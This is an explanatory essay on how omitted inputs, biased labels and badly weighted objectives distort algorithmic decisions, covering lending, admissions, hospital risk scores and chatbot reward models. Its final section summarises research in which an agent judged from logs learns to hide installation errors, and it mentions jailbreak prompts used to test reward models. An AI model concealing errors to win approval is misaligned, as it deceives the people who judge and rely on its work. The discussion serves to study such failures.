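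A wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. Someone who saw the −0.64 and blamed the officers might average each applicant's male and female predictions, which removes the measured bias by construction. When the researchers tried this, it penalised women by removing an advantage that had stood in for real qualifications. The resulting class had far fewer women and was much weaker academically than the one chosen by a model trained on the 396 criteria.

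Isley and colleagues use their result to offer another explanation for why Amazon's internal hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. A model could also have learned the same penalty from fair decisions if its inputs left out job-relevant facts that were more common among the men who applied. This is only a possibility in Amazon's case. No one, including a rejected applicant who discovered the penalty, could tell from it alone which explanation is right. Someone would have to add the likely missing facts to the inputs and see whether the penalty shrank.

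### Thin credit files

Credit scores are a better test of how much omitted inputs matter, because researchers can compare what the files contain with what borrowers later did. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit records for 50 million Americans, linked to data on their mortgages, incomes and backgrounds. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid a mortgage, so the researchers checked whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

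They measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

A lender with a noisy score has to rely more on group averages. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the market, the lender's estimate is a weighted average of the score indicated by an applicant's own information and the average for the applicant's group, and noisier information gets less weight. Suppose the group's average score is 640 and an applicant's file indicates 720. If the file gets three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 700, but if it gets only a quarter, the estimate is 660. With a cut-off of 680, the applicant gets the loan in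 the first case but not in the second. Someone in the same group whose file indicates 560 gains from the noise, since the estimate rises from 580 to 620, but it is still too low for a loan.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the gap in accuracy came from the scoring models or from the data in the credit files. They trained separate models for each group and tried giving minority borrowers more weight in training, but neither changed the gap much, with either simple models or machine learning. The contents of the files mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had held fewer kinds of loan. Together, these differences accounted for roughly half of the gap.

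The other half was concentrated among people with no past default, and its cause is less clear. To test whether missing payday loans explained it, Blattner and Nelson added records of these loans, which don't usually appear in ordinary credit files, but the gap didn't narrow. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers face more volatile incomes. If so, some of the gap comes from layoffs and other shocks that haven't happened yet, which no lender could find in a file.

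In the researchers' simulations of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the differences in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants corrected inefficient refusals. The effect is large for missing information, but the simulations leave out changes in interest rates and assume the extra precision without identifying data that would supply it. Thin credit files also tend to stay thin, because people who can't borrow have no way to build a record of repayment.

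More flexible algorithms may most benefit people with good credit files. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (*Predictably Unequal?*, 2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional models and machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning.

### Adding the missing data

The obvious remedy is to add the missing input. Zhao and Cochran tested this with bank account records, which show income, savings and spending that credit files leave out. Their study, for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, began with about 750,000 people who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They predicted who would seriously default within a year, then simulated a cautious lender that accepts up to a 3% risk of such a default.

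| Model | AUC | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit data only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression with bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit data only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning with bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

In Zhao and Cochran's study, adding bank data raised approvals by only half a percentage point, while switching to machine learning raised them by 2.5 points. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that better algorithms couldn't make up for thin files, because Blattner and Nelson studied the gap in accuracy between groups, and a method can improve predictions for everyone without closing that gap. The two studies also covered different people. Zhao and Cochran's data included only people with a bank account, an existing loan and a credit score. They expect that bank data would have helped more in a sample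 with more thin files, but say they can't be sure. The small gain is therefore good evidence about people who already have credit, but weak evidence about people who don't. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One helped fund Zhao and Cochran's study.

In a companion study of more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders, FinRegLab (2025) found that cash-flow data were particularly useful for judging young and financially constrained firms. This suggests that new data help more when a borrower's record is short.

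At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, adding bank data raised approvals less, or even reduced them, but fewer of the approved borrowers defaulted. Some people would therefore lose access to credit. Whether that harms them depends on the loan's value to the borrower, which the lender's objective omits. A borrower who stands to lose $6,000 by defaulting may be better off without the loan.

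Rent data would have helped Ruth, and lenders are starting to get it. Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, cites a survey in which 13% of American renters had their payments reported to credit bureaus in 2025. VantageScore's *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible* reports that adding rental history to the VantageScore 4.0 model identified up to 11% more defaults. People who reached a score of 620 with the help of rent data also repaid about as well as others with that score, which is consistent with rent having been a relevant missing input. However, VantageScore has an interest in these findings because it sells the score, and the 11% figure is the best result, not the typical one.

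*Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) summarises the Urban Institute's randomised trial with 269 tenants of six subsidised housing developments. Tenants whose rent the researchers had reported were 12 percentage points more likely to have a credit score than those still waiting to start. They also appeared to be 25% more likely to have a score close to prime. The trial was small and overlapped with pandemic aid and eviction protections. It measured whether tenants got scores, not whether lenders used them to make better decisions.

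Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey of American households to estimate who would gain and lose if rent reporting became universal. About 43% of renters had low credit scores or none and had never fallen behind on rent in the survey's data, so they could see relatively large improvements. Another 17% had low scores or none and had fallen behind, so they could expect a modest improvement at best and possibly a decline. The remaining 40% already had good scores, which rent reporting would barely change. These figures are rough because the survey recorded people's own opinions of their credit, and because Toh had to treat a low score as a sign of a thin file, though some low scores are accurate.

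The people who most need credit have the most to gain and to lose. Among renters who had been refused credit, gone without it or turned to lenders such as payday shops, 48% could see large improvements, compared with 40% of other renters. But 31% were in the group with modest gains or losses, compared with 9% of other renters.

The effect on tenants depends largely on which payments landlords report. Under "full-file" reporting, landlords report both late and punctual payments, and a tenant who has fallen behind can end up worse off than with no record. Many policymakers prefer "positive-only" reporting, in which bureaus receive only the punctual payments. A 2020 California law requires some landlords to offer it. Toh finds that positive-only reporting would protect most renters who have fallen behind, but warns that landlords checking prospective tenants may infer late payments from gaps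 in a record.

A scoring model could also learn to use missing records to predict risk. Suppose that, among the short-file applicants in the first example, a rent record appears only for people who always pay on time. If 13% of landlords report, an applicant without a record has an average risk of about 23%, close to the old 22%. If 90% report, the only people without records are the 60 in every 100 who pay late and the four on-time payers whose landlords don't take part. Their average risk is almost 29%, but the true risk for those four is 10%. As more landlords report, the model overestimates the risk of the remaining on-time payers by more. Nothing in their files would show that the landlord, not the tenant, caused the gap, but the tenants would know.

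### Leaving out race and sex on purpose

The law requires American lenders to leave race and sex out of their models, and the omitted-variable formula applies to these traits just as it does to rent. If a protected trait helps predict the outcome and is correlated with other inputs, those inputs will absorb part of its effect. A lender accused of treating women worse, as Goldman Sachs was over the Apple Card, may truthfully answer that its model doesn't use sex, but the model could still treat women and men differently.

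Removing every trace of a trait from data is difficult. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral wording before creating the embeddings, but a model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 81%. Fuster and colleagues considered whether a flexible mortgage model might similarly reconstruct race from the permitted inputs. They concluded that the unequal gains from machine learning came mainly from its greater ability to find complex patterns, and less from reconstructing race.

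Leaving out a trait also makes predictions less accurate if the trait carries information that no other input captures. In American lending, this loss of accuracy seems to be small. Blattner and Nelson built separate models for minority and other borrowers, which in effect included the trait. The two models relied on similar variables in similar ways, and separating them improved accuracy little. So the ban on using race doesn't explain why scores work less well for minority borrowers. Medicine may be different, since Isley and colleagues note that group membership can help predict some health risks.

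When a computer makes the decision, leaving out a protected trait narrows the gap between people who are alike in every other recorded respect. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that leaving it out can fail to narrow the gap when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. Suppose a loan officer believes that one group's risk of default is 10 points higher than another's, but the real difference is two points. If the model gives a single estimate for both groups, the officer may raise or lower both guesses but has no reason to change the difference between them, so the gap stays at 10 points. If the model gives a separate estimate for each group and the officer weighs it equally with their own belief, the gap falls to six points.

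Gillis and colleagues also tested this in an experiment. Participants guessed how well people had done on a maths test after seeing their age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. Those who saw an average for men and women combined predicted, on the whole, that men had done better, when in fact women had. Among participants who saw separate averages, the predicted difference nearly disappeared. These results are preliminary, and most participants don't seem to have believed that a woman would do worse than a man of the same age and education. Their mistake was about how age and education relate to maths scores differently for women and men, which they couldn't see from the combined average.

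## Bad proxies and how to tell them from omissions, with cases from health care

More data makes a model better at predicting its label, but that doesn't help if the label measures the wrong thing. An objective can also include everything people care about and still do harm by trading off one good against another at the wrong rate. To someone who can't inspect the objective, either fault can look like an omission, and sometimes the same problem can accurately be described as both.

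### Wrong weights

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied how much harm a badly weighted objective can do. They suppose that people value the world for a fixed list of attributes, and that engineers have trained an AI agent that values all of them. Both people and the agent always count more of any attribute as better. But the agent's objective is a tradeoff proxy, so the agent may exchange one attribute for another at different rates than people would.

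In one example, a restaurant's owners let an agent buy the ingredients and prepare the meals. The agent's objective includes the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, both measured accurately. Expensive ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. If the objective gives slightly too much weight to the number of meals, the agent will serve somewhat worse food than the owners would like, and if the weight is far too high, it may sacrifice satisfaction altogether.

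How bad this can get depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. An agent with a tradeoff proxy always moves to the frontier, because anywhere else it could increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome worth no more than a given amount exactly when some point on the frontier is worth no more than that amount. If every point on the frontier is good, the outcome must be good, because the agent always ends up there. To prove the other direction, they take a bad point on the frontier and construct a proxy that rises with every attribute but has its maximum at that point.

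In a simple case, the true value is *x* + *y*, where neither variable can be negative and *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 100. The frontier is the quarter-circle from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The true value is highest, at about 14.1, where *x* and *y* are both about 7.07, and lowest, at 10, at the two ends. The proxy *x* + *y*³/1000 rises with both *x* and *y*, so it omits neither. Its maximum is still at (10, 0), because small amounts of *y* add almost nothing to it.

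The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues don't say how likely training is to produce one. It also limits the damage, since a tradeoff proxy can't end up worse than the worst point on the frontier. The restaurant's owners could therefore ask in advance whether they would accept the worst menu that wastes nothing. If they wouldn't, they need to get the weights roughly right or stop the agent from optimising so hard.

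### Omission as a weight of zero

A wrong weight can do as much damage as leaving out a variable, so perhaps an omission is just a weight of zero. The table shows what happens under the same limit on *x* and *y* when the proxy is *x* plus some multiple of *y*.

| Weight on *y* | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
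| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

Here, omitting *y* differs only in degree from underweighting it. A weight of 0.5, half of what it should be, recovers more than four-fifths of the loss from omitting *y*, and doubling the right weight does no more harm than halving it. A designer who knows that *y* matters therefore needs only a rough estimate of how much.

That depends on *x* and *y* competing for the same budget. If each can instead reach 10 regardless of the other, any positive weight on *y*, even 0.001, leads to (10, 10), which is worth 20. With a weight of zero, the agent is indifferent to *y* and may leave it anywhere from 0 to 10. A robot with a clear path around a vase is in this position. Even a tiny weight on the vase would save it, so leaving the vase out of the objective could lose its whole value.

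Underweighting a variable and omitting it differ in practice, even where the arithmetic shows only a difference of degree. A restaurant whose agent underweights customer satisfaction still records it, so a manager can see it fall and raise the weight. If nobody measures satisfaction, someone has to find a way to measure it before the agent can give it any weight. Customers will notice the bad food in either case, but they can't see how many meals the kitchen is serving, and they may disagree with the owners, and with hungry people outside, about how many it should serve.

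### Proxies that only correlate

A correlated proxy raises a different problem because nobody wants the thing it measures. Neth points out that a correlation may hold in past data but vanish once somebody optimises the proxy.

Suppose clinics spend their budgets on good care, *x*, and on tests, *y*, and patients value only the care. A poor clinic provides 3 units of each, a middling one 5 and a rich one 7. Tests predict care perfectly across the three clinics because both depend on funding. The rich clinic's budget limits *x*² + *y*² to 100. If its managers start maximising the number of tests, they end up with 10 units of tests and no care, because the correlation came from differences in budget between clinics, and spending more of a fixed budget on tests leaves less for care.

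A system that only predicts a proxy doesn't act to increase it in this way. For example, a hospital that ranks patients by expected spending isn't trying to make them spend more. But the ranking can still favour some groups of patients over others, because the relationship between spending and need can differ between groups.

### Health spending as a label for health need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. Such software scores about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known study of this software and examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

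The researchers could see the product's inputs, scores and objective, as well as what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely can. Their main sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all insured. The software took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

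Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

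Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. The proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software had accurately learned that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. With the number of chronic illnesses held equal, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. A smaller share of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis. The study lists possible reasons, among them transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes to the gap. Without adjusting for illness, Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 against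 $7,540, because they were sicker, so comparing only the averages would have suggested the opposite gap.

To isolate the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
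| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to an index of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

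Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they knew the patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance.

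A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it probably still misses some illness among people with poor access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Choosing cost also made some sense, since one aim of these programmes is to save money.

We can describe the use of spending to measure need as either a bad proxy or an omission. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, and one receives $9,000 worth while the other receives $7,200. On the first description, the label measures care received when it should measure care needed, and the error is larger for the second patient. On the second description, need has two parts, met and unmet, and the label counts only the met part. Spending is then a subset proxy that omits $1,000 of the first patient's need and $2,800 of the second's. Both descriptions give the same errors and lead to the same repair,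 a label that includes unmet need.

The description does matter if someone takes "omission" to mean a missing input. Suppose the hospital adds to the model's inputs the fact that the second patient misses appointments because she has no car. The model will correctly predict that she'll cost less, and lower her score. Adding the fact therefore makes the model worse at choosing patients, even though it predicts spending more accurately.

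### Knee X-rays and patients' own reports of pain

Doctors' judgements can also be poor labels. Radiologists rate knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that this led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested this idea by training a neural network to predict pain directly from the X-rays.

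The survey *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the design. The data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on 1,295 others. The network predicted the patient's own pain score for each knee instead of a radiologist's grade. The team then measured the average difference in pain between racial groups after adjusting for severity, as measured first by the grades and then by the network's predictions.

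Black patients reported more pain on average. Adjusting for the doctors' grades reduced this racial difference by 9%, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. Results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education. The network's only input was the X-rays, so the images must have contained information related to pain that the doctors' grading scheme left out, an omission revealed by patients' reports.

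The training data mattered too. Networks trained without minority patients did worse than networks trained on equally many patients from a more varied group.

More than half of the racial gap in pain remained, and stress or other causes outside the knee may explain some of it. Pain reports are also a proxy, since two people with the same injury may describe their pain differently. A network could shrink the gap just by learning to recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so a study of this kind has to check that the network's predictions track pain among patients of the same race.

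The two medical cases differ in who could have noticed the fault. No patient could tell from her own care that the hospital's software gave Black patients the same score as healthier white patients. Finding that took records on tens of thousands of people. Knee patients had known for years that they were in more pain than their grades implied, and had said so when researchers asked. But they couldn't know whether the extra pain came from the knee itself, and it took thousands of their reports, matched to X-rays, to show that much of it did.

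### When removing inputs improves predictions

Sometimes no better label is available. In that case, a designer may be able to improve the predictions by giving the model less information.

In the two neighbourhoods described earlier, 20% of borrowers fail to repay, but creditors send 90% of bad debts to collections in the first and only 45% in the second. Suppose that every borrower has had one earlier loan, and that in each neighbourhood a quarter of borrowers are in lasting difficulty and fail to repay half of their loans, while the others fail to repay one in ten. A clean file is weaker evidence that an applicant will repay in the second neighbourhood, because more of the people who failed to repay there were never sent to collections. Among applicants with no collections entry, the true risk is therefore 16.7% in the first neighbourhood and 18.5% in the second.

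| Applicants with clean files | True risk | Prediction using neighbourhood | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 16.7% | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| Second neighbourhood | 18.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

A model trained to predict collections rates the first neighbourhood as riskier if its inputs include where applicants live, although the second is riskier. Without that input, and with equally many borrowers in each neighbourhood, it predicts a risk of 11.5% for everyone. That is too low for both groups, but the average squared error is smaller and the model no longer ranks the neighbourhoods in the wrong order.

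*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a general result about two models trained on the same imperfect label, one of which has an extra input. If, among people who are alike in every other input, the larger model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with the true outcome, the smaller model predicts that outcome at least as well. When the prediction is linear in the extra input, this means an input should be left out if, with the others held equal, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to include more information holds.

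Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, a synthetic version of the hospital's records. Both models predicted costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients. Removing the record of past spending made the model rely less on who had received expensive care before.

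Isley and colleagues found the same effect in their admissions data by adding a known bias to the labels. They raised men's scores and lowered women's, each by an average of up to 2.5 points, then trained models on the altered scores. With the largest bias, a model that used embeddings of the full application admitted almost no women. A model restricted to the 396 criteria that officers consider important predicted the altered scores less accurately but the original scores more accurately.

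The restriction worked because those criteria revealed little about gender. It worked less well when the researchers favoured applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Degree subject is a legitimate criterion, so the model could still learn the bias, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

The opposite-signs rule is hard to apply because nobody can calculate an input's correlation with an unrecorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. They simulated it for 25,918 felony arrests, where they knew who was arrested again but not who had committed another crime. Whether the model should use neighbourhood depended on the assumed link between neighbourhood and crime.

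### Telling the faults apart

Existing terms don't always separate these faults. Guerdan and colleagues note that researchers have used "omitted payoffs bias" both for problems with predictions, such as missing inputs and badly measured outcomes, and for cases where decision-makers care about more than the predicted risk. Their causal diagram distinguishes the outcome people care about, the recorded label that stands in for it, and the facts available to a human decision-maker but not to the model.

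A designer who suspects a fault can change one part of the system at a time and compare the results. The table shows what to expect from each change.

| Change | If an input is missing | If the label is biased | If a value has too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the variable as an input | Real errors shrink | Accuracy on the label may rise while real errors grow | Predictions may improve, but the system still neglects the value |
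| Replace the label | Most errors remain | Different people come out on top | This helps only if the new label counts the value |
| Change the weights | People with the same inputs still get the same score | The predictions are still wrong | Decisions move in the intended direction |

At Ruth's lender, the three changes would be to add rent records, replace the collections label and move the cut-off to reflect borrowers' losses. In the admissions study, adding inputs almost removed the bias that the model had shown with unaltered labels, which suggests that missing inputs caused it. In the hospital study, replacing the label changed the result even though the inputs stayed the same, which suggests that the label was the problem.

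Comparing labels doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels separately for Black and white patients. On the hospital data, it used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

These tests can mislead a designer who checks the results against the wrong outcome. In the collections example, adding the neighbourhood makes the model more accurate on held-back cases, just as adding a missing input would. Only a record of who failed to repay would show that the model had got worse. Similarly, if replacing the label changes the results, the two labels measure different things, but the change doesn't show which one is right. A hospital that wants to save money and one that wants to treat the sickest patients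 could reasonably choose different models from the same three.

Agreement on past cases isn't conclusive either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, where an agent's objective matches people's values for three of the four settings. The objective gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. Someone who compared the objective with people's values only on the other three settings would find no fault.

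Biased labels and omitted variables can also cancel each other out in an audit. In the admissions study, the model favoured women by about 0.64 points when the labels were fair. If officers had added *b* points to men's scores and taken *b* from women's, the measured bias towards men would have been roughly 1.82*b* − 0.64, which is about zero at *b* = 0.35. An auditor who changed the names and pronouns on each application would then report that the model treated men and women alike, although its labels were unfair to women and its inputs omitted a relevant variable. Isley and colleagues conclude that problems caused by omitted variables often can't be distinguished in practice from those caused by biased labels, and Amazon's hiring tool may be an example.

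Knowing the true outcome for even a few hundred people is often enough to tell a bad proxy from an omission. For crimes that nobody reports, there may never be a record of the true outcome. Other outcomes are missing only because nobody has asked about them. For example, insurance claims don't show that a patient skipped a scan because she couldn't get the day off work, but she could tell the hospital.

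## Omitted context and criteria in reward models

Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer, collecting many thousands of these choices. The choices train a reward model, whose scores train the chatbot. This lets an objective include qualities that nobody knows how to measure directly, such as tact. But the record of a choice usually contains only the question, the two answers and which answer was preferred. It leaves out who was choosing and why, what they couldn't see, and how things turned out for them. Some developers write down their criteria instead, but then the objective omits any criteria they didn't think to include.

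### From choices to scores

The usual method assumes that every answer *a* has a score *u*(*a*), and that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

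Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons. If 75% of people choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability. The reward model is a neural network that reads text, so it can also score answers that no one has compared. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

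The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. A 75% split in favor of A produces the same scores whether everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks the other option by mistake, or three-quarters of people love A and the rest hate it.

### Who is judging

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the judge's identity, a lapse of attention, or the instructions the judge was following. Although hidden context is an omitted input, it can have the same effect as an omitted value, because the objective can then give too little weight to the interests of some of the people it is meant to serve.

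Suppose answer A is worth +1 to 60% of users and −10 to the other 40%, while answer B is worth 0 to everyone. If each user picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons and its learned score is about 0.4 higher. The chatbot learns to give answer A, although its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4. Making the loss 1,000 instead of 10 wouldn't change any choices. The choices would also be the same if 60% of users gained 10 and 40% lost 1, although answer A would then be worth 5.6 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, however many there are.

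Their example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. The chatbot learns from their choices to mention the grants less. Most customers then have slightly less to read, but a poorer student may miss the chance to go to college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if developers compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by *Borda count* rather than majority rule. Borda count is a voting rule that here amounts to an answer's average win rate. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each of the others. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though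 most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have won. A's supporters could also make A win by pretending to rank B last, which would cut B's average to 40%. People who know how the system works therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Asking for ratings instead of choices would help if people rated honestly on the same scale, because ordinary regression would find the average of −3.4. But people can exaggerate ratings too, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

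Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model gives every answer a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*_b) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that people's reactions depend on something the model can't see. Developers can look into those answers, or train the chatbot on a low percentile of the distribution so that it avoids answers some people may hate.

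In the example, suppose the model is told that B is worth 0 to everyone. A 60% win rate then implies that A's mean is about a quarter of its standard deviation. This estimated mean is positive, although A's true mean is −3.4. But A's first percentile is about two standard deviations below zero, so a cautious system would choose B. It would also choose B if the stakes were reversed, giving up an average of 5.6, because the method can detect that people disagree but not who has more to lose.

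Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers combined the halves, which made the judges' goal in each comparison hidden context. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer when the prompt was a "jailbreak", designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, and how often it matched human judgments of helpfulness.

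| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, judged by its first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced the preference for harmful answers only when the researchers also used the distribution cautiously, but it did detect the hidden context. In another version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

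### When judges choose their own questions

Chatbot users often judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, so who they are affects both the question and the judgment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model that has no information about who is asking may learn to favour jargon for those topics, even when the person asking is a frightened patient. The omitted-variable formula describes the same mistake, since the effect of the judge's expertise, which the model leaves out, is attributed to the topic.

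Recording the missing variable may not be enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the Anthropic data in which every pair had been judged for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and told their reward models which goal each judge had. When the harmlessness judges had seen only prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the helpfulness judges only ordinary requests, the models couldn't separate the goal from the kind of prompt. All three designs scored just under 55% on pairs that broke this pattern, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed more exceptions into the training data, and rose further when they penalised the model for retaining information from the text that revealed the judge's goal.

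The same problem affects qualities of the answers themselves. In another experiment, the true reward was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters following instructions. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in training, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model was right on 67.8% of pairs like those in training but only 59.7% of pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. A developer who tested it only on pairs like those in training would have missed most of the weakness.

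Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning questions to people at random, varying one feature of an answer at a time, and asking judges for their reasons. Some datasets already record more about the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, highlights PRISM, which includes the backgrounds of 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Developers have fewer options when a dataset omits the relevant fact about a judge. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests borrowing sensitivity analysis from causal inference to estimate how far an unmeasured factor could change a result, but lists this as a topic for research.

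### What the judges can't see

Hidden context is information that the judge has and the reward model lacks. The judge can also lack information available to the AI system. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with simple examples in which an AI agent installs software and a person judges the work from a log.

In a version with invented numbers, an installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6 to the user. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows an error message, and −10 if the agent has hidden the message, because the user finds out later. When the log shows nothing, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the program, which would be worth 0. The judge therefore values an empty log at −1.

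| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on this judge's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding them would stop being worthwhile only if the judge thought that at least half of silent logs concealed a failure. The judge cares about failures and chooses sensibly given the evidence, so the problem comes from information missing from the log.

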